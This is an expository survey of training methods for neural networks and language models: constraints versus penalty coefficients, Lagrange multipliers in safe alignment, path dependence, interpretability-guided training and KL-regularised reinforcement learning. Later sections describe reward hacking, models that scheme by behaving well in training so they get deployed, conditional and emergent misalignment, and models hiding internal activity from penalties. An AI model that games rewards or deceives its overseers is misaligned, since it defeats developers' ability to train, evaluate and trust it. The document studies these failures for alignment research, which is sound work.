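Ramirez and colleagues counted the training runs needed to find a suitable penalty coefficient for a small network that recognises handwritten digits with at most 50 per cent of its weights active. They began with coefficients of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5 and 25.3 per cent of the weights active. They then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale until the result was within one percentage point of 50. The search took seven runs in total and ended at a coefficient of 0.221, with 50.5 per cent active. They cite an earlier experiment by Gallego-Posada and colleagues in which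 a constrained method reached the target in one run. In Ramirez and colleagues' own timing test, constrained training took less than 2 per cent longer per run.

The search took seven runs because the aim was to land close to the limit. The second run was already within the limit, with 25.3 per cent of the weights active and a training accuracy of 99.97 per cent. The final run reached 99.99 per cent but was slightly over the limit. The search would matter more on a harder task, where removing too many weights would reduce accuracy.

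In their second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points, split equally between two classes, and required the average probability it gives to class 0 to be at least 70 per cent. Only half the points belong to that class, so the requirement conflicts with accuracy, and overshooting it lowers accuracy further. They tried 20 values (zero and 19 from 0.0001 to 100), first as fixed penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for updating a multiplier.

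No fixed coefficient gave an average of 70 per cent. A coefficient of 1 gave 54 per cent, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75 per cent with an accuracy of 74 per cent. Larger coefficients also met the requirement, but accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. With an adjustable multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes brought the average within 0.1 points of 70 per cent, with an accuracy of 84 per cent. The five smallest step sizes failed because the multiplier grew too slowly to reach the necessary value in 10,000 steps.

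The multiplier settled at 1.83 in nearly all the successful runs, between the two coefficients on either side of the target. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer grid might well contain a coefficient that works. The experiment therefore shows that the range of usable coefficients is much narrower than the range of usable step sizes, whereas the cosine example showed that no usable coefficient exists. Training for longer can make up for a step size that is too small, but a wrong coefficient makes training converge to the wrong answer.

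Language-model developers also have to search for the right weight. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a designer who wants summaries of under 100 words. The usual approach is to add a reward for brevity, train the model, measure the summaries, then adjust the reward's weight and retrain until they are short enough.

### Whether anyone can check the requirement

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make developers more accountable, which would be true even if finding coefficients took no effort. The statement "this model meets the 70 per cent requirement" is true or false, so other people can check it and dispute it. Relaxing the requirement means changing the number 70, whereas a developer using a fixed penalty can relax it by lowering a coefficient, which looks like ordinary tuning. In one of their examples, a classifier is supposed to have no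 fairness gap between groups, but a developer could accept a small gap to gain accuracy and then report only the accuracy.

This is a good argument for stating levels, but it leaves open how to train. A company could publish a limit, train with a penalty and test the finished model against the limit. Ramirez and colleagues accept that someone can still measure the level a penalised model reaches, but they object that the penalised problem includes no level to compare it with, so the limit has to be written down somewhere else.

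Developers can also tune a constraint's limit as if it were a penalty coefficient. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) limits a language model's average harmfulness, as scored by another model, to 1.495. It reports choosing this limit because it balanced helpfulness and harmlessness well. A reader can check whether the model meets the limit, but the limit does not come from an independent safety requirement.

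### Losses that contain the level

The specification argument applies to fixed weighted sums but not to some other losses. One exception is the type of penalty that solved the cosine example, which applies only to the excess over the limit. Adding 5·max(0, x − 1) to either (x − 3)² or (x − 2)² puts the minimum at x = 1.

*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) proves a general version for several constraints. If the constrained solution also minimises the loss plus the constraints weighted by their multipliers, any penalty coefficients larger than those multipliers give exactly the same solutions as the constrained problem. The designer therefore needs only an upper bound on each multiplier instead of its value.

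A safe upper bound on the multiplier can be hard to find. With a target of 5, the multiplier is 8, so a coefficient of 5 is too small and x ends at 2.5. A very large coefficient can make gradient steps too large, because the slope changes abruptly at the limit. With a target of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, a step from just above the limit moves x down by 0.1 if the coefficient is 5 and by 9.6 if it is 100.

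Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train language models with this kind of penalty, which takes effect when the average harm score exceeds a threshold. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a coefficient of R/ε guarantees that the best policy exceeds the threshold by at most ε, because the penalty for a larger violation would exceed any possible gain in reward. The researchers trained their models with a moderate coefficient chosen without knowing R, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover those runs. Human judges preferred their model's answers in about 60 per cent of comparisons, but the researchers had also replaced the model that scores harm, so the penalty may not explain the preference.

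Dhillon and colleagues use a logarithmic barrier, which rises steeply as the model approaches a limit. For x ≤ 1 the added term is −μ log(1 − x), where μ is a small positive number. With μ = 0.1, a target of 3 gives x = 0.975 and a target of 2 gives x = 0.952. The slope of the barrier at these points is 4.05 and 2.10, close to the true multipliers of 4 and 2, although the designer did not supply them. Training gradually lowers μ, which brings the solution closer to the limit. For any fixed μ the barrier is an ordinary loss, but the schedule for lowering μ is a path rule.

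### Objections to using constraints

Ramirez and colleagues list several objections to their own position, including that many supposed requirements are really preferences. When no threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable models, a constraint would impose an arbitrary one, so they recommend a penalty. They also accept that a fixed penalty is simple to use and often good enough.

A designer who sets a constraint level must also choose one the model can reach. A penalised loss will usually produce some compromise, but an impossible constraint has no solution. Its multiplier grows without limit, which Ramirez and colleagues regard as a useful warning.

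Constrained training can be harder to run, though the evidence is mixed. Dhillon and colleagues found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate, so they chose the barrier. Both methods satisfied the constraints in their tests, but the barrier did better on the main task. A wide range of step sizes worked for the linear classifier, but that model has only three parameters and was trained on all its data at every step, so it is weak evidence about language models.

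In the monitoring task, training met the constraints only on average over the run. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the standard guarantees for language models also apply only to this average, although developers deploy the last model. They illustrate the problem with games like the earlier one with losses xy and −xy. If both players use a step size of α, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so they spiral outwards. To fix this, they update the policy and the multipliers using a prediction of the next gradient. They prove that this method converges to the solution when the policy can be any probability distribution, and to somewhere near it when the policy is a network.

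Finally, a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, and penalties have the same problem. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, a network had to fit a curve that never falls, and a penalty was applied to its slope at a fixed grid of points. The penalty dropped to zero while the curve still fell between some of the points. The designer still has to test the model on new data, but a stated level at least gives them something to test against.

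### Computing the multiplier before training

The argument against fixed coefficients is weaker if a designer can calculate the right coefficient from the stated level, which is partly possible for language models with a KL penalty.

Suppose a reference model gives two answers to a prompt with equal probability. The unsafe answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the safe answer scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. With a KL coefficient of 1 and a multiplier of λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(helpfulness + λ × safety) and rescales the results to add up to 1. To make the safe answer 75 per cent likely, λ must be 1 + ln 3, or about 2.10. If the unsafe answer's helpfulness rises to 2, the old λ makes the safe answer only 52 per cent likely, and λ must rise to about 3.10 to restore 75 per cent. The required multiplier changes with the task, as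 in the shifted-target example, but here the designer can calculate it from the scores without training a model.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, apply this method to real models:

1. They sample answers from the reference model and score them for helpfulness and safety.
2. They choose how much the average safety score must improve.
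3. They find the λ that achieves this improvement when they reweight the sampled answers as above. This means minimising a convex function with one variable per constraint.
4. They train the model once, with helpfulness plus λ times safety as the reward.

The KL penalty also gives each λ exactly one best policy, which removes the ties that made the weighted reward fail in the monitoring task. The training run has a fixed objective with a fixed coefficient, as the first view would predict, but the designer chose only the safety margin. The method requires a scored sample of answers instead of a search over full training runs.

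Huang and colleagues tested eight margins on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The predicted safety improvements were close to those of the trained models. The estimate of λ stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than 100 answers per prompt, especially for strict margins.

The calculation is exact only if the trained model can match the ideal reweighted distribution. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the one-shot method on the same base model with required improvements from 3 to 9 points. It tended to fall short of the smaller requirements and overshoot the larger ones. They got closer to the requirements by starting from the precomputed λ and correcting it after each pass through the data. The corrections used answers from the partly trained model,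 which a designer doesn't have before training. Their theory doesn't explain why this worked better, since the error bounds for both methods grow with the square root of the mismatch between the network and the ideal distribution.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a precomputed multiplier, λ, without further training. The language model generates several answers, and the system picks the one with the highest helpfulness minus λ times harm. They find λ by binary search on a small set of prompts. In their tests, values below the chosen λ exceeded the harm limit, and values above it reduced helpfulness more than necessary. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead of the specialised scoring models, changing λ made little difference, so meeting the limit depended on which model measured harm.

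They also warn that λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those in the calibration set. As a precaution, they suggest recomputing λ on many random resamples of the calibration prompts and using one of the higher values. A designer who keeps the same harm limit may still have to recalculate λ whenever the mix of prompts changes.

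## The view that objectives are only one way of producing updates

Limits and penalties both express what a designer wants a trained model to achieve. According to the fourth view, a loss produces updates that shape the network, but the resulting network may not pursue what the loss measures. Other rules can also produce updates, so on this view a loss is one of many rules that can determine the training path.

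### Rewards as a source of updates

Suppose an agent in state s takes a single action a and receives a reward R. The basic policy gradient method then changes the agent's parameters as follows:

θ ← θ + ηR ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the network gave the action. The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward only sets how far the parameters move, or reverses the move if it is negative, and the network need not receive it as an input. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner therefore suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

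Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button when the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button changes its network, but this gives it no obvious reason to press the button, because past updates strengthened computations about trash. Turner concludes that agents trained this way probably won't care mainly about reward. He also concludes that a reward function doesn't rank outcomes by how good they are, and he says much the same of losses.

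A variation on the example shows why a reward does not determine the agent's goal. If the trainer presses the button exactly when trash goes in the can, a reward for binned trash and a reward for button presses are equal in every training episode. They therefore produce identical updates, and identical networks if the starting weights and random choices are the same. But only the second would reward the robot for pressing the button itself.

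Turner limits his argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without learning a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about his essay, records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly passes rewards back to the states that lead to them, so its final policy must seek any sufficiently large reward within reach. Turner answers that such guarantees depend on conditions that real agents can't meet, such as trying every action. He accepts that the choice of algorithm may affect what an agent comes to value, but maintains that rewards act through local updates whichever algorithm is used.

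This is all consistent with the mathematics of the first view. The updates can follow the gradient of expected reward exactly and still produce a network that pursues something other than reward. Update rules that come from a loss are the ones that pass the symmetry test, and the fourth view gives no special reason to use only those rules.

### High and low path dependence

Controlling the training path gives a designer more influence when the path has a larger effect on the final model. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is extremely high, circuits (parts of a network that carry out particular computations) last from early training to the end, and different runs form different circuits. When it is extremely low, better circuits replace the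 early ones, and similar runs produce similar models.

| Question for a designer | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Do tests midway through training predict the final model? | Probably | Later changes may invalidate them |
| Do early interventions last? | They can | Their effects tend to disappear |
| Can another laboratory copy the method? | Small differences may change the result | The result should be similar |
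| Can a fixed preference, such as one for small circuits, predict the outcome? | No, the order of learning matters | Possibly |

Suppose a designer can verify that a model answers questions honestly, but only while the model is still fairly simple. If path dependence is high, that honesty is more likely to persist as the model becomes more capable. But high path dependence would also make it harder to build a training process with a known bias toward certain solutions, which some alignment proposals need.

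Hebbar and Hubinger took no firm position on which extreme is closer to the truth. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) lists evidence for both. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised very differently, and identical reinforcement learning set-ups sometimes succeeded and sometimes learned almost nothing, which suggests high path dependence. Grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic performs poorly for a long time and then settles on an exact algorithm, points to low path dependence. So does Mingard and colleagues' finding that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as random sampling of networks that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

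### Newer measurements

Repeated training runs of the same language model reach similar overall scores but produce models that answer some individual questions differently. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, with ten random seeds for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. The seeds determined the starting weights and the order of the training data. Accuracy was consistent except in two runs, but the models' agreement on individual multiple-choice questions was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

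*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the predictions of models from the same collection, trained with different seeds. The models grew more alike while they learned how common each word was, moved apart as they began to use context, and then slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, predictions ended further apart than at the start. The loss fell throughout, so a falling loss doesn't show that runs are heading for the same model. Seeds can matter in larger models too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of its 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly between seeds, even when the order of the data was fixed.

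Studies of training order have found smaller effects. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared a random order with three that sorted texts by linguistic measures of difficulty. Models trained in all four orders went through the same phases, and the differences in training stability shrank in larger models. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), training on several sets of human preferences in a different order made about as much difference as simply retraining.

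Path dependence also varies with the training method. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes. With minibatch gradient descent and a low learning rate, every setting reached at least 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training data, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent with the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed the gap. Adam reduced it to 4.3 percentage points, and a well-tuned version of gradient descent with weight decay removed it and reached 94.2 per cent test accuracy. A designer may therefore be able to choose how much the starting weights affect the trained network.

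The timing of an intervention also matters. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny disturbances at the start of training sent otherwise identical runs to different minima, but that the effect faded rapidly if the disturbance came later. The effect of a change to the data can instead emerge during later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) continued training a partly trained language model on 500 million tokens (word fragments) of either web text or safety text. Both versions then received the same training in following instructions, after which they refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. After further identical training on pairs of better and worse answers, chosen for general helpfulness, the web version's refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points and the safety version's by 24.

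These two versions had seen different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the path. A second experiment does, by training two models on the same web and safety texts in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, refusals fell by about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first. The order clearly mattered, but the early intervention held up less well. Training can therefore be sensitive to its path without preserving early circuits, although Hebbar and Hubinger suspected that the two go together.

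The advantage of safety text over web text also shrank, from 9.1 points to 0.5, as the added text fell from about 1 per cent of the earlier training tokens to about 0.01 per cent. The safety version also refused more harmless requests.

### When equal scores hide different models

The case for acting on the training path starts from the fact that very different models can earn the same training score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a coding agent whose reward combines passed tests with a score from another model. Several kinds of agent could earn the maximum reward: one that wants reward, a schemer that wants something else and behaves well so that developers will deploy it, or one with a collection of narrow habits that together fit every training task. These agents could act very differently after deployment. Which one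 training produces depends on influences such as pretraining, a bias toward simple solutions and the path that training takes.

A model's training history can leave differences that ordinary tests miss. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on such code and then on helpful and harmless answers. The models appeared increasingly aligned on standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task. A broader set of prompts would have exposed this problem. A successful schemer would be harder to expose, because it would behave well on any prompt it took to be part of training.

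If a model already behaves as well as possible on every training example, a loss that scores only behaviour has zero gradient and can't replace one motivation with another. An update rule that acts on the network's internals can, but so can a loss with a term for internal activity. The argument therefore supports using information about a network's internals, but doesn't show whether to put it in the loss or in the update rule.

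One reason to change the update rule rather than penalise unwanted activity is that a penalty may teach a model to hide the activity. Cloud and colleagues designed gradient routing to allow the learning but control where in the network it happens. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue more generally for designing optimisers to produce particular kinds of solution, not only to train faster. When they trained small networks on several digit-recognition tasks in turn, an optimiser called Shampoo, which accounts for interactions between parameters, caused less forgetting than Adam or AdamW. A designer could use Shampoo to protect earlier learning without adding a term for forgetting to the loss.

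### Intentional design

Thomas McGrath of Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks, proposes controlling what a model learns from each training example. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) calls this intentional design and illustrates it with text that solves arithmetic problems in pirate slang. Ordinary training on this text improves the model's arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate. The proposed alternative works as follows:

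1. An interpretability tool breaks the network's internal activity into features and labels them, for example as "pirate speech".
2. For each example, the system measures how strongly the gradient points along each active feature.
3. A person, or a language model that follows a written constitution, decides which of these changes to keep.
4. A training algorithm applies the chosen changes and leaves out the rest.

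McGrath reports that the obvious algorithm for the last step, projecting the pirate direction out of the gradient, fails because the model learns the slang another way. He concludes that a designer shouldn't fight gradient descent. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, its amount of slang is a + b, and the loss is ½(a + b − 1)², so fitting the data requires slang. From (0, 0), gradient flow goes to (½, ½). If a rule blocks all changes to a, training goes to (0, 1) instead, and the model uses just as much slang.

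*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a similar failure in language models. Narrow fine-tuning caused broad misalignment in 27.7 per cent of cases, and projecting a set of "persona" directions out of the weight gradient reduced this only to 26.6 per cent. Removing the same directions from the network's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced it to zero. Removing them from the activations changed what the network computed during training, and therefore the gradient of the loss, whereas the projection only filtered the gradient after it had been calculated.

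McGrath's example of a method that works also brings his proposal closer to the first view. To reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), Goodfire uses a detector to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. The detector runs on a frozen copy of the model, so training can't alter the activity it reads. The method kept working over billions of tokens of training, but a reward computed this way is an objective that someone can fix in advance. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast episode with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam, likewise describes successful methods as ways to shape the loss landscape. McGrath adds that some changes to the gradient's flow have also worked in Goodfire's experiments so far, so his proposal includes both kinds of method.

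Critics worry that training with interpretability tools will make those tools useless for checking the finished model. A reply in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, an online discussion, distinguishes penalising bad thoughts, which can teach a model to hide them, from choosing which parts of a gradient to use. McGrath suggests training with tools that need little compute and testing with different, more thorough ones. He concedes that this protection is limited if all the tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent information.

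### If different routes end in similar models

If path dependence is low, only the loss and the data matter much, and work on the training path is mostly wasted. Some newer measurements support this objection. Larger language models converge faster across seeds, data order matters less as models grow, and adding safety text late in training has almost no benefit when that text is a tiny share of the training data. Developers of the largest models might therefore gain less from changing the training path than small experiments suggest.

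Defenders of path rules can reply that agreement on predictions or benchmark scores doesn't show agreement on goals, which none of these studies measured. They can also point out that low path dependence weakens the case for temporary interventions more than for permanent ones. In the altered masking game, for example, the run's endpoint didn't depend at all on its starting point, but the masks still kept the run from reaching the minimum of the summed losses because they applied at every step.

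### The standard for choosing a path rule

A designer has to choose a mask, an optimiser or a constitution by some standard, and that standard looks like an objective one level up. Mallen and Shlegeris describe how this could happen when developers test a model, change the training and try again, because they then select for models that do well on their tests as well as for models that earn reward. McGrath himself recommends judging interpretability tools by whether they make training produce the desired results, and then improving them by that measure. Someone who holds the first view could say that path rules only move the objective from the training code to the developers' decisions.

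Someone who holds the fourth view can accept this and reply that developers also choose losses by some standard, so the regress gives no reason to prefer losses to path rules. That standard also need not be an objective in the strict sense, since it may be a judgement developers make after looking at a few finished models. Training has far less opportunity to exploit mistakes in a few dozen such judgements than mistakes in a loss that acts on millions of updates.

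This difference shrinks as developers automate the choice. If a language model applies a constitution to every training example, its errors can influence every update, much as errors in a loss would. The procedure may still have no objective under the strict definition, but the designer would face the familiar risk that training exploits flaws in the standard.

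## Whether the route matters when the optimum is the same

If constraints on the training path are only modified objectives, two training rules with the same optimum should produce much the same model. Training language models with a KL penalty allows an unusually clean test, because the optimum has an exact formula. Researchers can choose two rules that provably share an optimum, train a model with each and compare the two.

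### The optimum under a fixed reference

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

J(p) = (average reward under p) − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p gives the probability of each answer y to a prompt, p_ref is the frozen reference model and β is the penalty coefficient. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, the best policy is

p\*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. KL(p ‖ p\*) is the average, under p, of log p(y) − log p\*(y). Substituting the formula for p\* gives

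KL(p ‖ p\*) = KL(p ‖ p_ref) − (average reward)/β + log Z = log Z − J(p)/β

KL divergence is positive unless the two distributions are identical, so only p\* maximizes J. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The better answer's probability at the optimum is then e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

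### What resets do to the optimum

If the developer makes this optimal model the new reference and trains again with the same β, the second stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so its optimum is proportional to p_ref(y) exp(2r(y)/β). After k stages the exponent is kr(y)/β, the same as in a single run with a penalty of β/k. Resetting the reference once makes two stages, so it has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. In the example, the better answer's probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88 after one reset and 0.95 after two.

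The analysis in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) implies that, when answers are either right or wrong, each stage adds 1/β to the log-odds of a right answer. With β = 1, a model that starts with 1 per cent right answers reaches 60 per cent after five stages and 99.6 per cent after ten. The penalty never stops this rise, because it measures only the divergence from the model at the start of each stage. For a model that starts at 50 per cent, the second stage raises the share of right answers from 73 to 88 per cent. The KL divergence from that stage's reference is 0.07, while the divergence from the original model grows from 0.11 to 0.33.

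If β is very large, each stage moves the model only slightly, and many stages trace a smooth path p_ref(y) exp(t r(y)), where t = k/β. Every point on this path is the optimum of a single objective with penalty coefficient 1/t, so stopping early is equivalent to choosing a fixed penalty. This conversion from t to 1/t works for any rewards and any reference model, whereas early stopping in least squares has no such universal conversion to an ordinary squared penalty.

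The equivalence holds only if every stage reaches its optimum and the model can represent any set of probabilities. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei et al., 2026) shows that unfinished stages add a drift away from the exact sequence. To see why the second condition matters, suppose a single parameter θ controls the answers to two prompts. On the first, the better answer has log-odds θ and a reward of 1. On the second, one answer has log-odds 2θ and neither answer is rewarded. Starting from θ = 0 and summing the objective over both prompts, two full stages with β = 1 end at θ = 0.427, while one run with β = ½ ends at 0.448. Real networks share parameters across prompts in far more complicated ways, so for them the formula is an approximation even when training runs to completion.

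### Trust regions limit speed, not distance

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) measures divergence from the policy just before each update. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this divergence needs a limit. The training answers come from the old policy, so the algorithm reweights them to estimate how well the new policy would do. The possible error in this estimate grows with the square of the largest divergence between the two policies. Small updates therefore keep the estimate reliable, and if the estimated gain exceeds the possible error, the update must improve the policy.

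Like the capped steps in the round bowl, this limit slows training but doesn't restrict how far the model can eventually move. In the two-answer example, TRPO with a KL threshold of 0.01 per update raises the better answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.57, then 0.64, and to about 0.99 after ten updates. Cutting the threshold to a quarter roughly doubles the number of updates needed. By contrast, a limit of 0.11 on the divergence from the original model would keep the probability from rising above 0.73, however long training ran.

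Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) replaces the threshold with clipping. It divides each sampled token's new probability by its old one. Once this ratio has moved too far in the direction that the update favours, typically by 20 per cent, the token stops contributing to the gradient. Qi and colleagues point out that a single token's ratio is a noisy estimate of how far the whole distribution has moved. Clipping applies when a rare token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100 that moves less than 1 per cent of the total probability, but not when a common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81 that moves 19 per cent. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) adds that clipping does not strictly bound even the ratio.

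Limiting how fast the policy changes can determine whether training works, even when the goal is the same. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on maths problems, using four methods. None penalised moving away from the original model, so all four had the same goal of getting more answers right. The copy of the model that generated the answers was up to 64 updates out of date. At 8 and 32 billion parameters, the two methods that didn't limit the policy's movement lost much of their accuracy partway through training. PPO-style clipping and a KL penalty towards a recent snapshot both prevented these collapses, and the snapshot penalty was faster. At 8 billion parameters, training accuracy first reached 50 per cent after about 200 updates with the snapshot penalty and 640 with clipping.

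### Many policies with a perfect score

The route can also matter when training does reach an optimum. Dymetman notes that with right-or-wrong rewards and no penalty, every policy that gives only right answers scores 1, whether it always gives the same answer or varies them. Which of these policies training reaches therefore depends on the path it takes.

Two training rules can approach the same perfect reward but produce models whose answers differ greatly in variety. Suppose a model gives two right answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.6. Training in stages with a KL penalty multiplies both right answers' probabilities by the same factor, so they stay in the ratio 3 to 1 and reach 0.74 and 0.25 when the model is right 99 per cent of the time. Gradient flow without the penalty behaves differently if the model has one parameter per answer and probabilities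 proportional to the exponentials of these parameters. Each right answer's parameter then rises at a rate proportional to its current probability, so the likelier answer pulls ahead. At 99 per cent accuracy the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.04, and the second approaches zero if training continues forever.

Dymetman links this kind of narrowing to evidence that models trained on right-or-wrong rewards succeed more often on a single attempt but solve fewer problems when allowed many attempts. A weak KL penalty helps only if the network can represent the ideal mixture; otherwise it can favour the wrong compromise. In one of his examples, under a sufficiently weak penalty, a policy that is right 98 per cent of the time but gives one answer 88 per cent of the time scores higher than one that is right 93 per cent of the time and keeps the original variety of answers.

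### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or reward over-optimisation, occurs when training raises the score by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how a reward model degrades on unfamiliar answers. The model picked the better of two answers 75.91 per cent of the time when they resembled its training data, but only 58.10 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing, when they contained tokens that its training data did not support.

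Under the formula for the optimum, such errors can come to dominate the model's answers. Suppose a model gives good and bad answers about equally often, and a nonsense answer once in 10,000 times. The reward model scores good answers 1, bad answers 0 and, wrongly, nonsense 2. With β = 1, the optimum after five stages has 96 per cent good answers. After ten stages it has 18 per cent good answers and 82 per cent nonsense. A single run with β = 0.1 has the same optimum as ten stages, so in theory the two methods are equally vulnerable to reward hacking.

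Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in early experiments with GPT-3 models. In place of human judges, a large "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used these labels to train and test smaller reward models, then trained a language model to score highly on one of them. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller reward model's score kept rising. The gold score followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data.

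With a KL penalty, the runs stopped moving earlier, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without one, so Gao and colleagues compared the penalty to early stopping. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the policies still differed, because at a given distance the penalised ones scored higher on the smaller reward model.

PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why. They also warned that their result on the penalty could depend heavily on the training settings. Their experiments did not settle whether two routes towards the same optimum could differ in true reward.

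### Resets against weaker penalties

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their main task was summarising Reddit posts. As in the 2022 experiments, a gold reward model supplied the preferences and judged the results. They trained models from the openly available Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families, using GRPO with a KL penalty. In some runs they kept the reference model fixed, and in others they reset it to the current model at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps. They tuned β separately for the two methods. The table gives the percentage of posts for which the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to the dataset's own.

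| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| Reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points for three models and made almost no difference for the fourth. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets did better than the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with a fixed reference.

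Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of fixed KL coefficients on Pythia 1B, and none worked as well as resets. *Scaling Up RL* had introduced resets because the KL term was coming to dominate the loss, but if that were the whole explanation, a weaker fixed penalty should work just as well. One comparison was between a fixed penalty of 0.06 and resets with a penalty of 0.3, which have the same optimum after five stages. At step 1,200, the end of the sixth stage, these two runs had similar scores from the reward model they were trained on, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets. By then, the resets had the same optimum as a slightly weaker fixed penalty of 0.05.

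Ackermann and colleagues also tried lowering the coefficient during training. In stage i the coefficient was β/i and the penalty was still measured from the original model, so each stage had the same optimum as the corresponding stage with resets. This schedule did better than a fixed coefficient but worse than resets. They suggest that each new reference keeps the model near the good region it has just reached, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original model lets it drift away.

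Resets were less successful on a second task, following general instructions, where GPT-4.1 nano judged the answers. For a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the win rate was 17.4 per cent with resets and 16.9 per cent with a fixed reference. For larger models, resets did worse than the fixed reference, at 27.1 against 27.6 per cent for 1.5 billion parameters and 49.2 against 52.8 per cent for 3 billion. The summarisation results show that the route can matter a great deal, but they do not show that resets are generally better.

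### Flatter regions as an explanation

Ackermann and colleagues propose that resets lead the model to regions where the reward changes gradually, and that reward models are more accurate there. Their argument has three steps:

1. If small changes to the parameters barely lower the average reward, small changes to the answers should barely lower it either.
2. If the true reward changes gradually between similar answers, a reward model that gives two similar answers very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them.
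3. Training that avoids sharp peaks in the score therefore avoids some of the reward model's mistakes.

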